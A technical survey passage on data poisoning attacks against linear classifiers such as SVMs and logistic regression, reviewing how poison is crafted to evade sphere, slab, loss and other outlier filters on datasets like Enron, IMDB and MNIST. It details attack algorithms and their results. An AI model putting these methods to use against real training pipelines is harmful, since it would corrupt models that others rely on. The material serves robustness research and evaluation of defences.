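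The attacker can shift the poison in a direction perpendicular to θ without changing its margin under the current model. The extra dimensions in the recovery formula make such shifts possible. When the learner retrains, it may put some weight on that direction to fit the poison. The algorithm then looks for a new attack against the new model.

Pulling the centroids together also weakens the slab filter, because a fixed threshold permits a larger displacement when the centroids are closer. In the example, the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.79 units. If the estimated centroids coincided, the slab formula would give zero for every point, so the filter would delete nothing.

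Defenders can keep the poison from moving the filter by estimating the centroids from data that the attacker cannot tamper with. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) tests sphere and slab filters whose centroids come from a separate initialisation set. The attacker knows these filters but cannot change them, so they are fixed.

### Small poisoned fractions

Turning the slab is much harder at ε = 0.03 than at ε = 0.3. The positive centroid in the example moves less than 6% of the way towards the poison. To stay level with the negative centroid and still make the slab formula zero, the poison must be 4.2 units from the clean positive centroid instead of 1.63, which requires a sphere radius of about 4 units. A less extreme attack could use part of the permitted slab displacement and turn the slab less.

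The measurements fit this explanation. On MNIST-1-7, Steinhardt and colleagues found a training loss of at most 0.12 for ε up to 0.05 and concluded that the dataset is safe at that level. Dogfish gave qualitatively similar results. A loss of 0.12 would limit the test error to about 12% if the approximations behind M hold and the random search did not miss a much worse attack. Koh and colleagues describe the result more strongly, saying that no attack can significantly raise the test error on these datasets at small ε if the defender uses both filters. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence from the concrete attacks at ε = 0.3.

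Koh and colleagues also tried gradient search on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3. It raised the test error by 1.1 percentage points when the search kept the filter estimated from the clean data, and by 7.5 points when it re-estimated the filter as the poison moved. The SDP attack had raised it by 39 points. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because Koh and colleagues limited pixels to valid values, which restricts the attacker, and set each filter to delete 5% of the data instead of 30%, which helps the attacker.

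Koh and colleagues suggest that their search may have suffered from poor step sizes or starting points, or that gradient methods may work poorly when the poisoned fraction is large. The search may also have failed to take advantage of turning the slab. Each step moves the poison in the direction that raises the test loss, returns it to the current feasible set, and only then updates the centroids. A sideways move that helps only by changing the filter does not raise the test loss at that step, so the gradient does not point toward it. The SDP instead optimizes the poison's locations and the resulting centroids together.

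## Word counts and other integer inputs

The semidefinite program works only with inner products, so it cannot restrict poisoned inputs to whole-number word counts. Attacks on Enron and IMDB need this restriction because a defender can immediately delete any input with other values. Koh and colleagues point out that even a valid set of counts may not match any grammatical sentence, so these attacks rely on the defender having too much data for people to read.

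### The worst document for a given model

The algorithm for fixed filters needs only one change. In each round, the attacker now minimises the margin y⟨θ, x⟩ over the whole-number vectors that pass the sphere and slab filters. The quadratic program becomes an integer quadratic program, which can take a lot of computation to solve.

Without the whole-number condition, the search takes place in a two-dimensional plane. With it, the attacker has to decide on a count for every word. Under the sphere filter alone, raising the count of word i from k to k + 1 changes the squared distance from the centroid μ by

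(k + 1 − μᵢ)² − (k − μᵢ)² = 2k + 1 − 2μᵢ

and changes the margin by yθᵢ. The attacker has a budget of r² and wants to spend it on the words that lower the margin most. This resembles the knapsack problem, in which someone picks items with different prices and values under a fixed budget, and which is NP-hard. The slab filter adds a second budget.

Integer inputs are much harder to handle in the exact bilevel problem than in the minimax version, because each integer problem in the minimax version involves a single document and a fixed model. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a number, such as a house price, partly from categories such as the neighbourhood. Each category has its own column, and exactly one column per categorical feature must equal 1. The paper combines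 these conditions with the learner's optimality conditions in a single problem. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, found the optimum only for toy versions with one poisoned point and at most two features of each type.

### A valid bound from impossible documents

A defender who only wants an upper bound can drop the whole-number condition. The larger set still contains every real document, so the computed U(θ) cannot fall and remains at least M. But the worst points in the larger set are usually not documents. Under the sphere filter alone, the worst point is the centroid shifted along −yθ, which changes the count of every word with a nonzero weight, often by a small fraction.

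The relaxed bound can be very loose. Suppose the centroid is at zero, the limit on squared distance from it, r², is 10, and each of 1,000 words lowers the margin by w every time it occurs. If counts can be fractional, the attacker can set all 1,000 to 0.1. The squared length is then 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the margin falls by 100w. A real document with a squared length of 10 can contain at most ten words, once each, and lowers the margin by only 10w. The relaxation overstates the attacker's gain tenfold because a count of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a count of 1 but adds only a hundredth as much to the squared length.

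The attacker still needs real documents. A document found by an integer solver is valid poison even if it is not the worst one, but in that case its loss cannot be used in the upper bound. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore took the upper bound from the relaxation and the attack from whole-number solutions. The proposition on the duality gap no longer applies to this pair. It holds for any feasible set, including a set of whole-number vectors, so a solver that found the exact worst document in every round would restore the guarantee.

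### Enron and IMDB under the oracle filter

Steinhardt and colleagues used Gurobi to find approximately optimal documents for Enron. IMDB, with a vocabulary of 89,527 words, was too large even for an approximate solution, so they solved the relaxation and applied randomised rounding, which turns a count of 2.3 into 3 with probability 0.3 and into 2 with probability 0.7. The expected count is still 2.3, so the expected margin does not change.

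Both datasets were much easier to attack than the image datasets, even though the poison had to pass the combined sphere and slab oracle filter. On IMDB, the attack raised the test error from 12% to 23% at ε = 0.03. The test set has 25,000 reviews, so 750 poisoned reviews caused about 2,750 extra mistakes, more than three for each one added. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that IMDB's many irrelevant words make it easier to attack.

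Label flipping failed again. The gradient attack used on images did not apply, because word counts cannot change in arbitrarily small steps.

The gap between the upper bound and the attack was relatively large on both text datasets. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute it to the relaxation, which raises the bound, and to the imperfect solver and rounding, which weaken the attack. The results show that IMDB is vulnerable, but not how much damage the best attack could do. Koh and colleagues later reached test errors of 29% on IMDB and 24% on Enron at the same ε, but against milder filters.

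### Why rounding breaks the sphere constraint

Rounding preserves a point's average position but tends to move it away from the centroid. A count with fractional part p has variance p(1 − p) after rounding, so the rounded point x̂ satisfies

E‖x̂ − μ‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

In the example with 1,000 counts of 0.1, the last term is 1,000 × 0.09 = 90, so rounding raises the expected squared length from 10 to 100. A rounded document contains about 100 words, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it has almost no chance of containing ten or fewer. The sphere filter would delete almost every copy. Rounding causes less trouble with the slab filter because displacement along the line between the centroids is linear in x, so rounding doesn't change its average. A point on the edge of the slab may still land outside it after rounding.

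In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues dealt with this by optimising against a stricter sphere than the filter really used, which left some room for rounding. The example shows the cost of this approach:

| Point | Sum of counts | Squared length before rounding | Expected squared length after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 counts of 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 counts of 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
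| 10 counts of 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The attacker would have to cut the squared radius from 10 to 0.1 to bring the spread-out point's expected squared length after rounding down to 10. That smaller sphere also excludes the ten-word document, which needs no rounding and passes the real filter. Koh and colleagues note that a conservative threshold leaves the attacker fewer options and generally weakens the attack.

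Rounding each coordinate separately also fails for categories. If the relaxed solution places a house half in one neighbourhood and half in another, then half the time separate rounding puts it in both or in neither. Drawing a single category, with the fractions as probabilities, would avoid this, but rounding may still achieve little. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues report that treating categories as continuous and then converting them to 0 or 1 did not improve an earlier regression attack when its developers tried it, so they left the categories fixed. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues' method optimises the numerical features first, then switches each poisoned point to the categories with the largest or smallest weights and keeps the switch if it does more damage. On the house-price and healthcare data they tested, it caused larger prediction errors than the earlier attack.

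### Making the constraint linear

Koh and colleagues replaced the stricter sphere with a limit on the expected squared distance after rounding. If this is at most r², the expected distance is at most r, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Expanding the squared distance gives

E‖x̂ − μ‖² = Σ E[x̂ᵢ²] − 2⟨x, μ⟩ + ‖μ‖².

Only the first term is not linear in x. Write f(x) for the expected square of a single count x after rounding. If x is between k and k + 1, the rounded count is one of these two numbers, so f follows the straight line from k² to (k + 1)²:

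k² + (2k + 1)(x − k) = (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1).

The slopes of these lines are 1, 3, 5 and so on. Because they increase, each line is the highest of them all on its own interval, and therefore

f(x) = max over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1).

For x = 2.3, the lines for k = 1, 2 and 3 give 4.9, 5.5 and 4.1. The maximum, 5.5, is the expected square, while 2.3² is 5.29.

A number is at least the maximum of several lines exactly when it is at least as high as each of them. The attacker can therefore introduce an extra variable tᵢ for each word and write the sphere constraint as

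Σ tᵢ − 2⟨x, μ⟩ + ‖μ‖² ≤ r²,

tᵢ ≥ (2k + 1)xᵢ − k(k + 1) for every word i and every k.

These conditions are all linear in x and t. In practice, Koh and colleagues use only as many lines for each word as that word's highest count in the dataset. The slab constraint and the margin are already linear, so the search for the worst point becomes a linear program.

A tenth of a word now uses a tenth of the budget for a whole word, so the point with 1,000 counts of 0.1 uses 100 units and no longer passes. The relaxed attacker can reach a total count of at most 10, the same limit as for a real document.

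Koh and colleagues found that the solutions tend to be nearly whole numbers. Linear programming theory explains this for the worst-point search, where some optimal solution has no more fractional counts than there are active constraints linking different words. The sphere contributes one such constraint and the slab another, so at most two of IMDB's 89,527 counts need to be fractional. With the sphere filter alone, at most one does. Rounding that count in whichever direction uses less of the budget gives a valid document whose margin is within one word's weight of the lowest possible.

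The same constraint could also tighten the upper bound. At whole numbers f(x) equals x², so every document that passes the sphere filter also satisfies the linear constraint, and the maximum over the new set is still a valid bound. If all the lines are included, this bound is never looser than the plain relaxation's, because f(x) is at least x² everywhere. In the example, it removes the entire tenfold overstatement. Koh and colleagues used the linear program only to build attacks, and left open whether their improvements could tighten upper bounds.

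### Repeating the rounded points

Rounding also spreads the poisoned points apart, which makes them easier for some filters to detect. If the attacker rounds the same point twice, the expected squared distance between the two results is 2Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For the 1,000 counts of 0.1 this is 180, so the two documents are typically about 13 apart, although each is about 10 from the centroid.

To keep the poison concentrated, Koh and colleagues round fewer points and add each result two or three times. On Enron at ε = 0.03, adding each result three times would leave about 41 distinct documents instead of 124. The expected average of the poison stays the same, but with fewer independent roundings the actual average can stray further from the intended point. Three copies alone are not enough to evade a filter that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. Against that filter, it probably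 helps more that the linear program's solutions are nearly integer, because repeated roundings of such a solution differ in only a few words.

### What the repairs added on Enron

Koh and colleagues tested the linear program as part of their gradient attack on Enron, with poisoned fractions of up to 3%. They ran five filters separately against the attack and scored it by the lowest of the five resulting test errors. Removing only the linear program lowered that error by a few percentage points. The simpler attack that moved every point separately was much weaker, but it also lacked a smoothed hinge loss, so the linear program accounts for only part of the improvement. The comparison did not test repetition separately.

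Rounding still somewhat weakened the attack against the loss filter. A count of 0.01 rounds to 1 one time in a hundred. If that word has a large weight, the rounded document can have a high loss even though the original point had a low one. Koh and colleagues say this is why the loss filter reduced the error on Enron by a few points.

Better rounding did not make the 2017 attack effective against the loss filter. When Koh and colleagues added the linear program and the repeated points to the attack, the test error on Enron still reached only 10.0%. At small ε, the learner may never fit the high-loss documents that this attack picks, however well they are rounded.

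## Searching for stronger attacks with gradients and target parameters

When the poisoned fraction is small, the minimax attack can waste poisoned points by choosing ones that the learner never fits. An attacker who wants to cause test errors has to optimize for them directly, or at least keep the minimax method from choosing such points.

Koh and colleagues developed three such searches. All of them produce concentrated poison, and the two-point theorem shows that this concentration does not weaken the attack against a fixed convex filter. All three handle word counts with the linear constraint and repeated rounding. None is guaranteed to find the worst attack, so each result is only a lower bound on the possible damage.

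### Five filters and one score

In the main experiments, the attacker adds points amounting to 3% of the clean data. The defender fits one of five filters to the clean and poisoned data together, then deletes the 5% of each class with the highest scores:

| Filter | Score of a point x with label y |
|---|---|
| Sphere | ‖x − μ_y‖ |
| Slab | absolute value of ⟨x − μ_y, μ₊ − μ₋⟩ |
| Loss | hinge loss of (x, y) under a model trained on all the data |
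| SVD | ‖x − VVᵀx‖ |
| Nearest neighbour | distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour |

The loss filter resembles the slab filter, but it learns its direction from the data instead of using the line between the centroids. In the SVD filter, the columns of V are the main directions of the data, and the defender uses just enough of them to explain 95% of the data's total squared length.

An attack's score is again the lowest of the five test errors, so an attack that passes four filters but fails against the fifth gets a low score.

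The attacker also uses the test set in the search, and Koh and colleagues report errors on the same test points. They justify the attacker's access to the test set as a worst-case assumption, but it may make the attacks look somewhat stronger than they would be on fresh data, especially on Enron, which has only 1,035 test e-mails.

The defender always fits the filter to the poisoned data, but the attacker's search can either use a filter fitted once to the clean data or refit the filter as the poisoned points move. Koh and colleagues refitted it in their first experiments with gradient ascent. They used the fixed filter to compare the three attacks, because refitting helped only slightly when the poisoned fraction was small.

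### Gradient ascent through the learner's optimum

The gradient attack takes as input the clean data, the test data, the feasible set, the poisoned fraction and a step size. It starts from randomly chosen clean points with flipped labels, using only those that still pass the filter. The labels then stay fixed because they cannot change gradually.

To improve a poisoned input x, the attacker must know how the trained model θ̂ responds to a small change in x. At the learner's optimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero. It must be zero again after x moves and the learner retrains, so the shift in θ̂ has to cancel the change that x made to the gradient. This gives

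∂θ̂/∂x = −H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ(θ̂; x, y)/∂θ∂x,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the regularised training loss with respect to θ. If g is the average gradient of the test loss at θ̂, the chain rule gives the gradient of the test loss with respect to x:

−gᵀH⁻¹ ∂²ℓ(θ̂; x, y)/∂θ∂x.

The formula leaves out a constant factor for the point's share of the training data, which only changes the step size. Each round of the attack has four steps:

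1. Train the model on the clean and poisoned data.
2. Compute gᵀH⁻¹, which is the same for every poisoned point.
3. Move each poisoned point a small distance along its gradient.
4. Replace any point that has left the feasible set with the nearest feasible point.

With refitting, the attacker updates the filter before the next round. The feasible set in step 4 combines the sphere and slab filters with any limits on valid inputs.

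The Hessian H has about 26 million entries for Enron and would have about 8 billion for IMDB. Koh and colleagues avoid building the Hessian by using conjugate gradients, which finds H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying H by vectors. This still takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to do it after every retraining.

The hinge loss causes another difficulty. It consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere and H is just λ times the identity matrix. For a poisoned point with a margin below 1, the formula then reduces to yg/λ. Every positive poisoned point moves in the direction g and every negative one in the direction −g, whatever the rest of the training data look like. The formula misses the resistance from clean points that would cross the margin as the model changes. Koh and colleagues therefore compute the gradient with a smoothed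 loss,

δ log(1 + exp((1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)/δ)),

which approaches the hinge loss as δ shrinks but is curved near a margin of 1. Clean points near the margin now contribute to H, so the gradient takes their resistance into account.

The full attack moves only two distinct points, one per class. It gives the larger share of the poison to the smaller class, in the same proportions that random label flips would produce on average. On Enron, about 70% of the poison is therefore labeled spam.

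With refitting, the attack raised the test error on Enron from 3% to 13% at ε = 0.01 and to 21% at ε = 0.03, although a figure caption in the paper gives 23% for the latter. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 5% and 8% at the same two values of ε, and on MNIST-1-7 it hardly changed. Much of the resistance of MNIST-1-7 is due to the slab filter, since the attack without the filter raised the error there to 4% at ε = 0.01. Without refitting, the test error on Enron at ε = 0.03 was 18.3%.

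Gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum, and the attack was too slow to run on IMDB. Its main advantage is generality. It needs no target model, and because it works directly with the test loss, the attacker can replace the test set with any inputs they want misclassified.

### Choosing the target model first

If the attacker knew which bad model to aim for, the bilevel problem would reduce to finding poisoned data that makes training produce that model. The second attack by Koh and colleagues starts by choosing the target model's parameters, θ*, which they call decoy parameters.

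A good target has a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. If its clean loss is too high, some other model will fit the clean and poisoned data better, and the learner will choose that model instead. Koh and colleagues produce candidates in four steps:

1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Flip the labels of the test points and keep those whose loss under this model is above a threshold.
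3. Add r copies of each to the clean data.
4. Train a new model on the result and use its weights as a candidate target.

The threshold removes flipped points that the clean model already fits. These include test points that the model misclassifies, since their flipped labels match its wrong predictions.

Koh and colleagues give an informal reason to expect a low clean loss. The target has the lowest total loss on the clean and flipped points together, so its total there is no higher than the clean model's. Its average clean loss can therefore exceed the clean model's by at most

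(number of flipped points / n) × (average loss of the clean model on the flipped points).

They argue that this is small if there are few flipped points and the clean model fit their original labels poorly. The candidates in the experiment do not meet these conditions well. On Enron, the thresholds keep between 45% and 95% of the test points, and r ranges from 1 to 33, so there are between 466 flipped points (11% of the clean data) and about 32,000 (nearly eight times the clean data). The flipped points are also the ones with high loss after the flip, whereas the argument assumes low loss. The bound is therefore often loose, and the attacker has to try the targets to find out which are achievable.

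Nine values of r and eleven thresholds give 99 candidates for Enron. Koh and colleagues drop any candidate that has both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which leaves 48. On IMDB, where each attempt takes longer, they keep 18.

The flipped test points help the attacker find a bad model, but adding them to the training data is a weak attack. When Koh and colleagues added selected test e-mails with flipped labels to the Enron training data, the test error rose by just 2 percentage points at ε = 0.03, even with only the sphere filter in place. The other attacks are stronger mostly because they also control the features.

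### Solving for the poison

With θ* fixed, retraining drops out of the attacker's problem, and only the zero-gradient condition from the two-point theorem remains. The clean data's average gradient at θ*, written g_C, is now a known vector. Put a share ε₊ of the poison at x₊ with a positive label and a share ε₋ at x₋ with a negative label, where the two shares add up to ε. For an SVM, the attacker then solves

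minimise ‖g_C + λθ* − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖²

subject to ⟨θ*, x₊⟩ ≤ 1, ⟨θ*, x₋⟩ ≥ −1, and both points feasible.

Here λ is the penalty weight when the learner divides the total loss by n. The two inequalities keep each poisoned point's margin at or below 1, where the hinge loss has the gradient used in the formula. For fixed shares, the unknown points enter linearly inside the squared norm, so the problem is convex whenever the feasible set is convex.

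If the minimum is zero, the learned model is exactly the target θ*. Otherwise a gradient of some length s is left over, and the strong convexity from the penalty keeps the learned model within s/λ of θ*. With λ = 0.09, the value for Enron, a leftover gradient of length 0.01 means a distance of at most about 0.11.

In the one-dimensional example with r = 42, let the target be θ* = −0.025, which misclassifies every clean point. The clean gradient there is −2. If all the poison has a positive label, its share is 0.1, so the attacker needs −2 − 0.1x₊ = 0, apart from a tiny term for the penalty. Solving this gives x₊ = −20 without any search or retraining. This point passes the filter and has a margin of 0.5 under the target.

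If the shares ε₊ and ε₋ are also unknown, the products ε₊x₊ and ε₋x₋ make the problem non-convex in this form. Koh and colleagues therefore try seven divisions of the poison, from all positive to all negative. They retrain the model on each solution and keep the solution that gives the highest test error. For Enron, 48 targets and seven divisions require solving 336 convex problems.

The attacker could remove the non-convexity by solving for u₊ = ε₊x₊ instead of x₊. The sphere constraint then becomes ‖u₊ − ε₊μ₊‖ ≤ ε₊r₊, which is convex in u₊ and ε₊ together, and the other constraints become linear. Moreira Costa and colleagues use a similar substitution in their exact formulation for logistic regression, but there the learner's weights are also unknown, and their products with the poison variables remain non-convex. Fixing a target removes those products. The grid would still be useful because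 it selects the division by test error, and the division with the smallest leftover gradient does not always do the most damage.

Koh and colleagues found that an attack that aimed for a very bad target model but could not reach it sometimes caused more errors than one that exactly reached a less bad target.

A target also lets the attacker plan for the loss filter, which depends on the trained model that the poison is meant to change. If a gradient attack only allowed poison with a low loss under the current model, the poison could barely change that model. With a target, the attacker can instead require a low loss under θ*, because the trained model should end up close to it. Together with the limit on the margin, this requirement confines the poison to a band just inside the target's margin.

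The method chooses candidate targets without using the filters, so all of them might be unreachable under a stricter defence. The convex problem also requires a convex feasible set. With more than two classes, a grid over the shares quickly becomes too large.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also starts from target parameters, but optimises all εn points separately. Its Gradient Canceling attack moves the points by projected gradient descent until their gradients cancel those of the clean data. Other attacks add points one at a time and provably converge to any reachable target.

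### Adding a target to the minimax attack

The third attack keeps the minimax algorithm, which picks the point with the highest loss under the current model in each round, but adds a condition:

ℓ(θ*; x, y) ≤ τ.

Koh and colleagues use τ = 0.25, so every poisoned point must have a margin of at least 0.75 under the target. Such a point has a high loss under the current model and a low one under θ*, so training on it pushes the model towards θ*. If the model moves that way, the loss on the poisoned points falls and they are likely to pass the loss filter.

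The extra constraint lowers the combined loss that the attacker can force. Ignoring the penalty, the learner can always choose θ* and incur its clean loss plus at most ετ, which is 0.0075 at ε = 0.03. The constraint therefore rules out attacks whose high combined loss comes from poisoned points the learner never fits. The attacker accepts a lower minimax objective to do more damage to clean accuracy.

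With target parameters, the attack on Enron produced a test error of at least 23.7% under all five filters, compared with 10.0% under the loss filter without target parameters.

The algorithm chooses a label in every round, so it needs no grid search over the class shares and extends easily to more classes. On all ten MNIST digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% under the sphere filter and to 13.7% under the loss filter. Like the original minimax attack, the algorithm works with non-convex feasible sets but suits only indiscriminate attacks.

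### The three attacks compared

The test errors below are for ε = 0.03, without refitting, and are the lowest under any of the five filters. The times are for attacks on Enron under the sphere filter alone:

| Attack | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| Target parameters | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
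| Minimax with target parameters | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The target-parameter attack was more than 600 times faster than gradient ascent, even though gradient ascent also had a graphics processor. The target-parameter attack avoids the inverse Hessian and solves convex problems that standard software handles well. The minimax attack took 28 minutes to process its first target, which already gave an error of 23.0%.

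The two target-based attacks on Enron differ by about 12 e-mails out of 1,035. Random rounding alone changes the results from run to run, so this difference is weak evidence that the minimax version is stronger. Gradient ascent trails the target-parameter attack by about 43 e-mails, and refitting narrows that gap.

All three attacks do far better than label flipping, and they show that none of the five filters on its own protects an SVM on Enron or IMDB. Koh and colleagues did not test the filters in combination, but combining the sphere, slab and loss filters might not help much, because the poison already satisfies the sphere and slab constraints together and the two target-based attacks add a constraint for the loss filter.

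### A heuristic without retraining

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) ask whether an attacker needs bilevel optimisation to poison a linear classifier. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, places poisoning points where one class is densest and gives them the label of the other class. The two classes then overlap, so no straight boundary can separate them.

The attacker estimates the density of the chosen class at x as the average of

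exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h)

over a sample of its points xᵢ, where h is the average distance between pairs of them. To reduce the number of variables, the attack builds x as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen members of the class and adjusts only the weights by gradient ascent. About 15 members were enough for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 features per image. The attack never trains the classifier and does not need the real training data, only a similar sample.

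Cinà and colleagues compared it with gradient attacks on pairs of classes, using 400 training images for MNIST and 300 for CIFAR-10. At the highest level of poisoning, the attacker added 100 and 75 images, so ε was 0.25:

| Dataset and classifier | BetaPoisoning | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVM | about 11 seconds | 123–168 seconds |
| MNIST, logistic regression | about 11 seconds | 261–460 seconds |
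| CIFAR-10, SVM | 6–7 seconds | 40–116 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 7–9 seconds | 1.8–4.9 hours |

BetaPoisoning did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier had little regularisation. It may still be far from the worst case. In a two-dimensional example in the same paper, the point that maximises the validation loss lies far from the dense region where BetaPoisoning puts its poison. BetaPoisoning may have matched the gradient attacks only because they were poor at finding the best points.

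The experiments also used no filter, and a tight slab filter would easily catch the poison. The poison lies near the centroid of the wrong class, so its displacement from the centroid of its labeled class, measured along the line between the two centroids, is about the full distance between them.

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) confirm in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* that the poison forms a tight cluster near that centroid. They designed four filters for this pattern, and two identified the poison perfectly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. One of those two reverses the usual nearest-neighbour rule by flagging points that are unusually close to their neighbours. By default, it measures closeness as the average distance to the nearest 10% of the dataset. If poison made up only 3% of the data, most of those neighbours would be clean, so the same setting might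 not detect Koh and colleagues' clusters.

### Rotating the boundary by altering existing points

Astorino, Gaudioso and colleagues (2025), in *Difference of Convex programming in adversarial SVM*, study an attacker who changes existing training points instead of adding new ones. The aim is to turn the decision boundary as far as possible from the original. If w′ is the original weight vector, the attacker minimises

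½‖w‖² + C₁|⟨w, w′⟩| + C₂ × (total hinge loss on the altered data)

over both the new weights w and the changes to the points, with a limit on the length of each change. The middle term is smallest when the new boundary is at right angles to the old one. This resembles choosing target parameters, except that the method finds the target and the data that support it in a single optimisation.

The obstacle is again a product of two unknowns, because the hinge loss contains the inner product of w with each change δ. The method rewrites it as

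⟨w, δ⟩ = ¼(‖w + δ‖² − ‖w − δ‖²),

which is one convex function minus another. The hinge loss can take the same form, and algorithms for differences of convex functions can then look for a good solution. They do not guarantee a global optimum. Nor does the learner necessarily choose w, because the learner's own objective lacks the middle term. Astorino and colleagues therefore retrain an SVM on the altered data and measure its accuracy on the points they left alone.

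On eight synthetic datasets, average accuracy fell by 20.8 percentage points with 5% of the data points altered, 18.8 with 10% and 17.4 with 15%. The average effect shrinks as the share of altered points rises, contrary to the paper's claim that it grows.

The individual results also do not fit the description of the test. For the 150-point datasets at 5%, every accuracy is a multiple of one seventh. One classifier scores 100% before the attack, although it misclassifies 19 of the 150 points. A test on the 95% of points that the attacker left alone would have included some of those errors. The results do fit a test on about seven points, but accuracies measured on so few points are too noisy to show a trend. If those seven were the only unaltered points, the attack changed almost the whole dataset.

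The limit on each change was also loose, and in some runs a point could move by up to ten times its own length with no filter to stop it. The formulation may still be useful, but these experiments are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a small share of the data against a defender who removes outliers.

### Local search on the exact problem

Moreira Costa and colleagues (2026) searched for strong attacks on logistic regression and also tried to certify the best one. They gave the exact problem to Ipopt, a solver that finds local optima. Ipopt adjusts the poison and the model's weights together, so it does not retrain the model after every step. They ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result.

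They repeated this on five random splits of each of their eight datasets, alternating the poison's labels between the classes. The average search took less than a second on every dataset except Spambase, where it took between 8 and 68 seconds.

The damage varied widely between datasets. On a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points with 5% poison and by 29 points with 20%. On a breast-cancer dataset, the corresponding losses were only 1.4 and 9.9 points. On Spambase, the classifier became almost useless with at least 10% poison, as the correlation between its predictions and the true labels was close to zero.

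No filter was in place, so these losses cannot be compared with the results on Enron and IMDB. Moreira Costa and colleagues suggest that a dataset may resist poisoning better when the clean model classifies its points with large margins, because the weights must change more before any prediction flips. They did not test this explanation in their experiments.

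## What makes a dataset or a target model hard to poison

An attack can miss its target parameters because the search was poor or because no set of εn feasible points leads the learner to them. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed to reach a given target. It also describes an attack that provably approaches any target that some training set can produce.

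### A lower bound on the number of points

The bound compares the target θ* with any rival model θ. The learner chooses θ* only if its total loss on the clean and poisoned data is no higher than the rival's:

L(θ*; C) + L(θ*; P) ≤ L(θ; C) + L(θ; P).

Here the loss on each point includes the learner's penalty on large weights. Rearranging gives

L(θ*; C) − L(θ; C) ≤ L(θ; P) − L(θ*; P).

The left-hand side is the target's extra clean loss, which the poison has to make up. One poisoned point can make up at most

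A(θ) = max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y),

so the attacker needs at least

(L(θ*; C) − L(θ; C)) / A(θ)

points. Every rival gives a valid bound, and the highest one is the most informative. Suya and colleagues work without a filter, but the argument holds for any fixed feasible set.

In the one-dimensional example with n = 200 and r = 42, the target θ* = −0.025 has a loss of 1.05 on every clean point and the rival θ = 0 has a loss of 1, so the target's extra clean loss is 200 × 0.05 = 10. The best poisoned point is (−40, +1), with a loss of 1 under the rival and 0 under the target. The attacker therefore needs at least 10 points. Ten copies of (−40, +1) make the target tie with its rivals, and an eleventh makes it the learner's only choice, so the bound is almost exact. At ε = 0.1, the attacker has 20 points, about twice as many as this target requires.

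### An attack that approaches the target

The attack adds one point at a time:

1. Train the model on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find the feasible point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target by the most.
3. Add that point, and repeat until the largest difference falls below a chosen tolerance.

The attacker doesn't have to fix the number of points in advance, as Koh and colleagues' target-parameter attack requires.

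The largest difference in step 2 also serves as the measure of distance from the target. Retraining on all the data in every round means always picking the best model for all past losses. If θₜ is the model in round t, the regret of this rule gives

A(θ₁) + … + A(θ_T) ≤ Regret(T) + (extra clean loss of θ* over the clean model).

If the penalty is strongly convex and the loss has bounded slope, the regret grows only like log T, so the average distance falls like (log T)/T, up to a constant factor due to the penalty. The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, one over the square root of the number of points, but the faster rate follows from the theorem. The guarantee applies to the closest of the T models, which may not be the last.

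The target's extra clean loss appears in both the guarantee and the lower bound. A target that fits the clean data almost as well as the clean model needs few poisoned points. This supports Koh and colleagues' preference for targets with low clean loss.

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on SVMs without a filter. They computed the lower bound for the model that the attack actually reached, using the intermediate models from a second run as rivals:

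| Dataset and intended test error | Points used | Lower bound | Points used as a share of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, 5% | 1,737 | 874 | 13% |
| MNIST-1-7, 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 42% |
| MNIST-1-7, 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 48% |
| Dogfish, 10% | 32 | 15 | 1.8% |
| Dogfish, 20% | 89 | 45 | 4.9% |
| Dogfish, 30% | 169 | 83 | 9.4% |

The lower bound is about half of the attack's size on Dogfish and 50–79% of it on MNIST-1-7. It comes closest to the attack's size on Adult, a census dataset with 57 features, where the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one cluster of low-income people. That attack used between 1,866 and 2,163 points, and the lower bounds were 86–89% of those numbers. A better attack might narrow the gap by using fewer points, or a rival model from outside the attack's run might give a higher bound.

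These bounds apply to particular target models. Another model with the same test error might take fewer points to reach, so an attacker may need fewer than 3,850 points to cause 10% error on MNIST-1-7.

Against SVMs, the attack caused about as much overall error as Koh and colleagues' target-parameter attack, but against logistic regression it caused far more. On MNIST-1-7, with 3,907 poisoned points and a target of 15% error, it cut accuracy to 87.1%, while the older attack left it at 97.1%. Suya and colleagues attribute the difference to the older attack's objective, which is highly non-convex for the logistic loss.

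### A threshold from a single gradient

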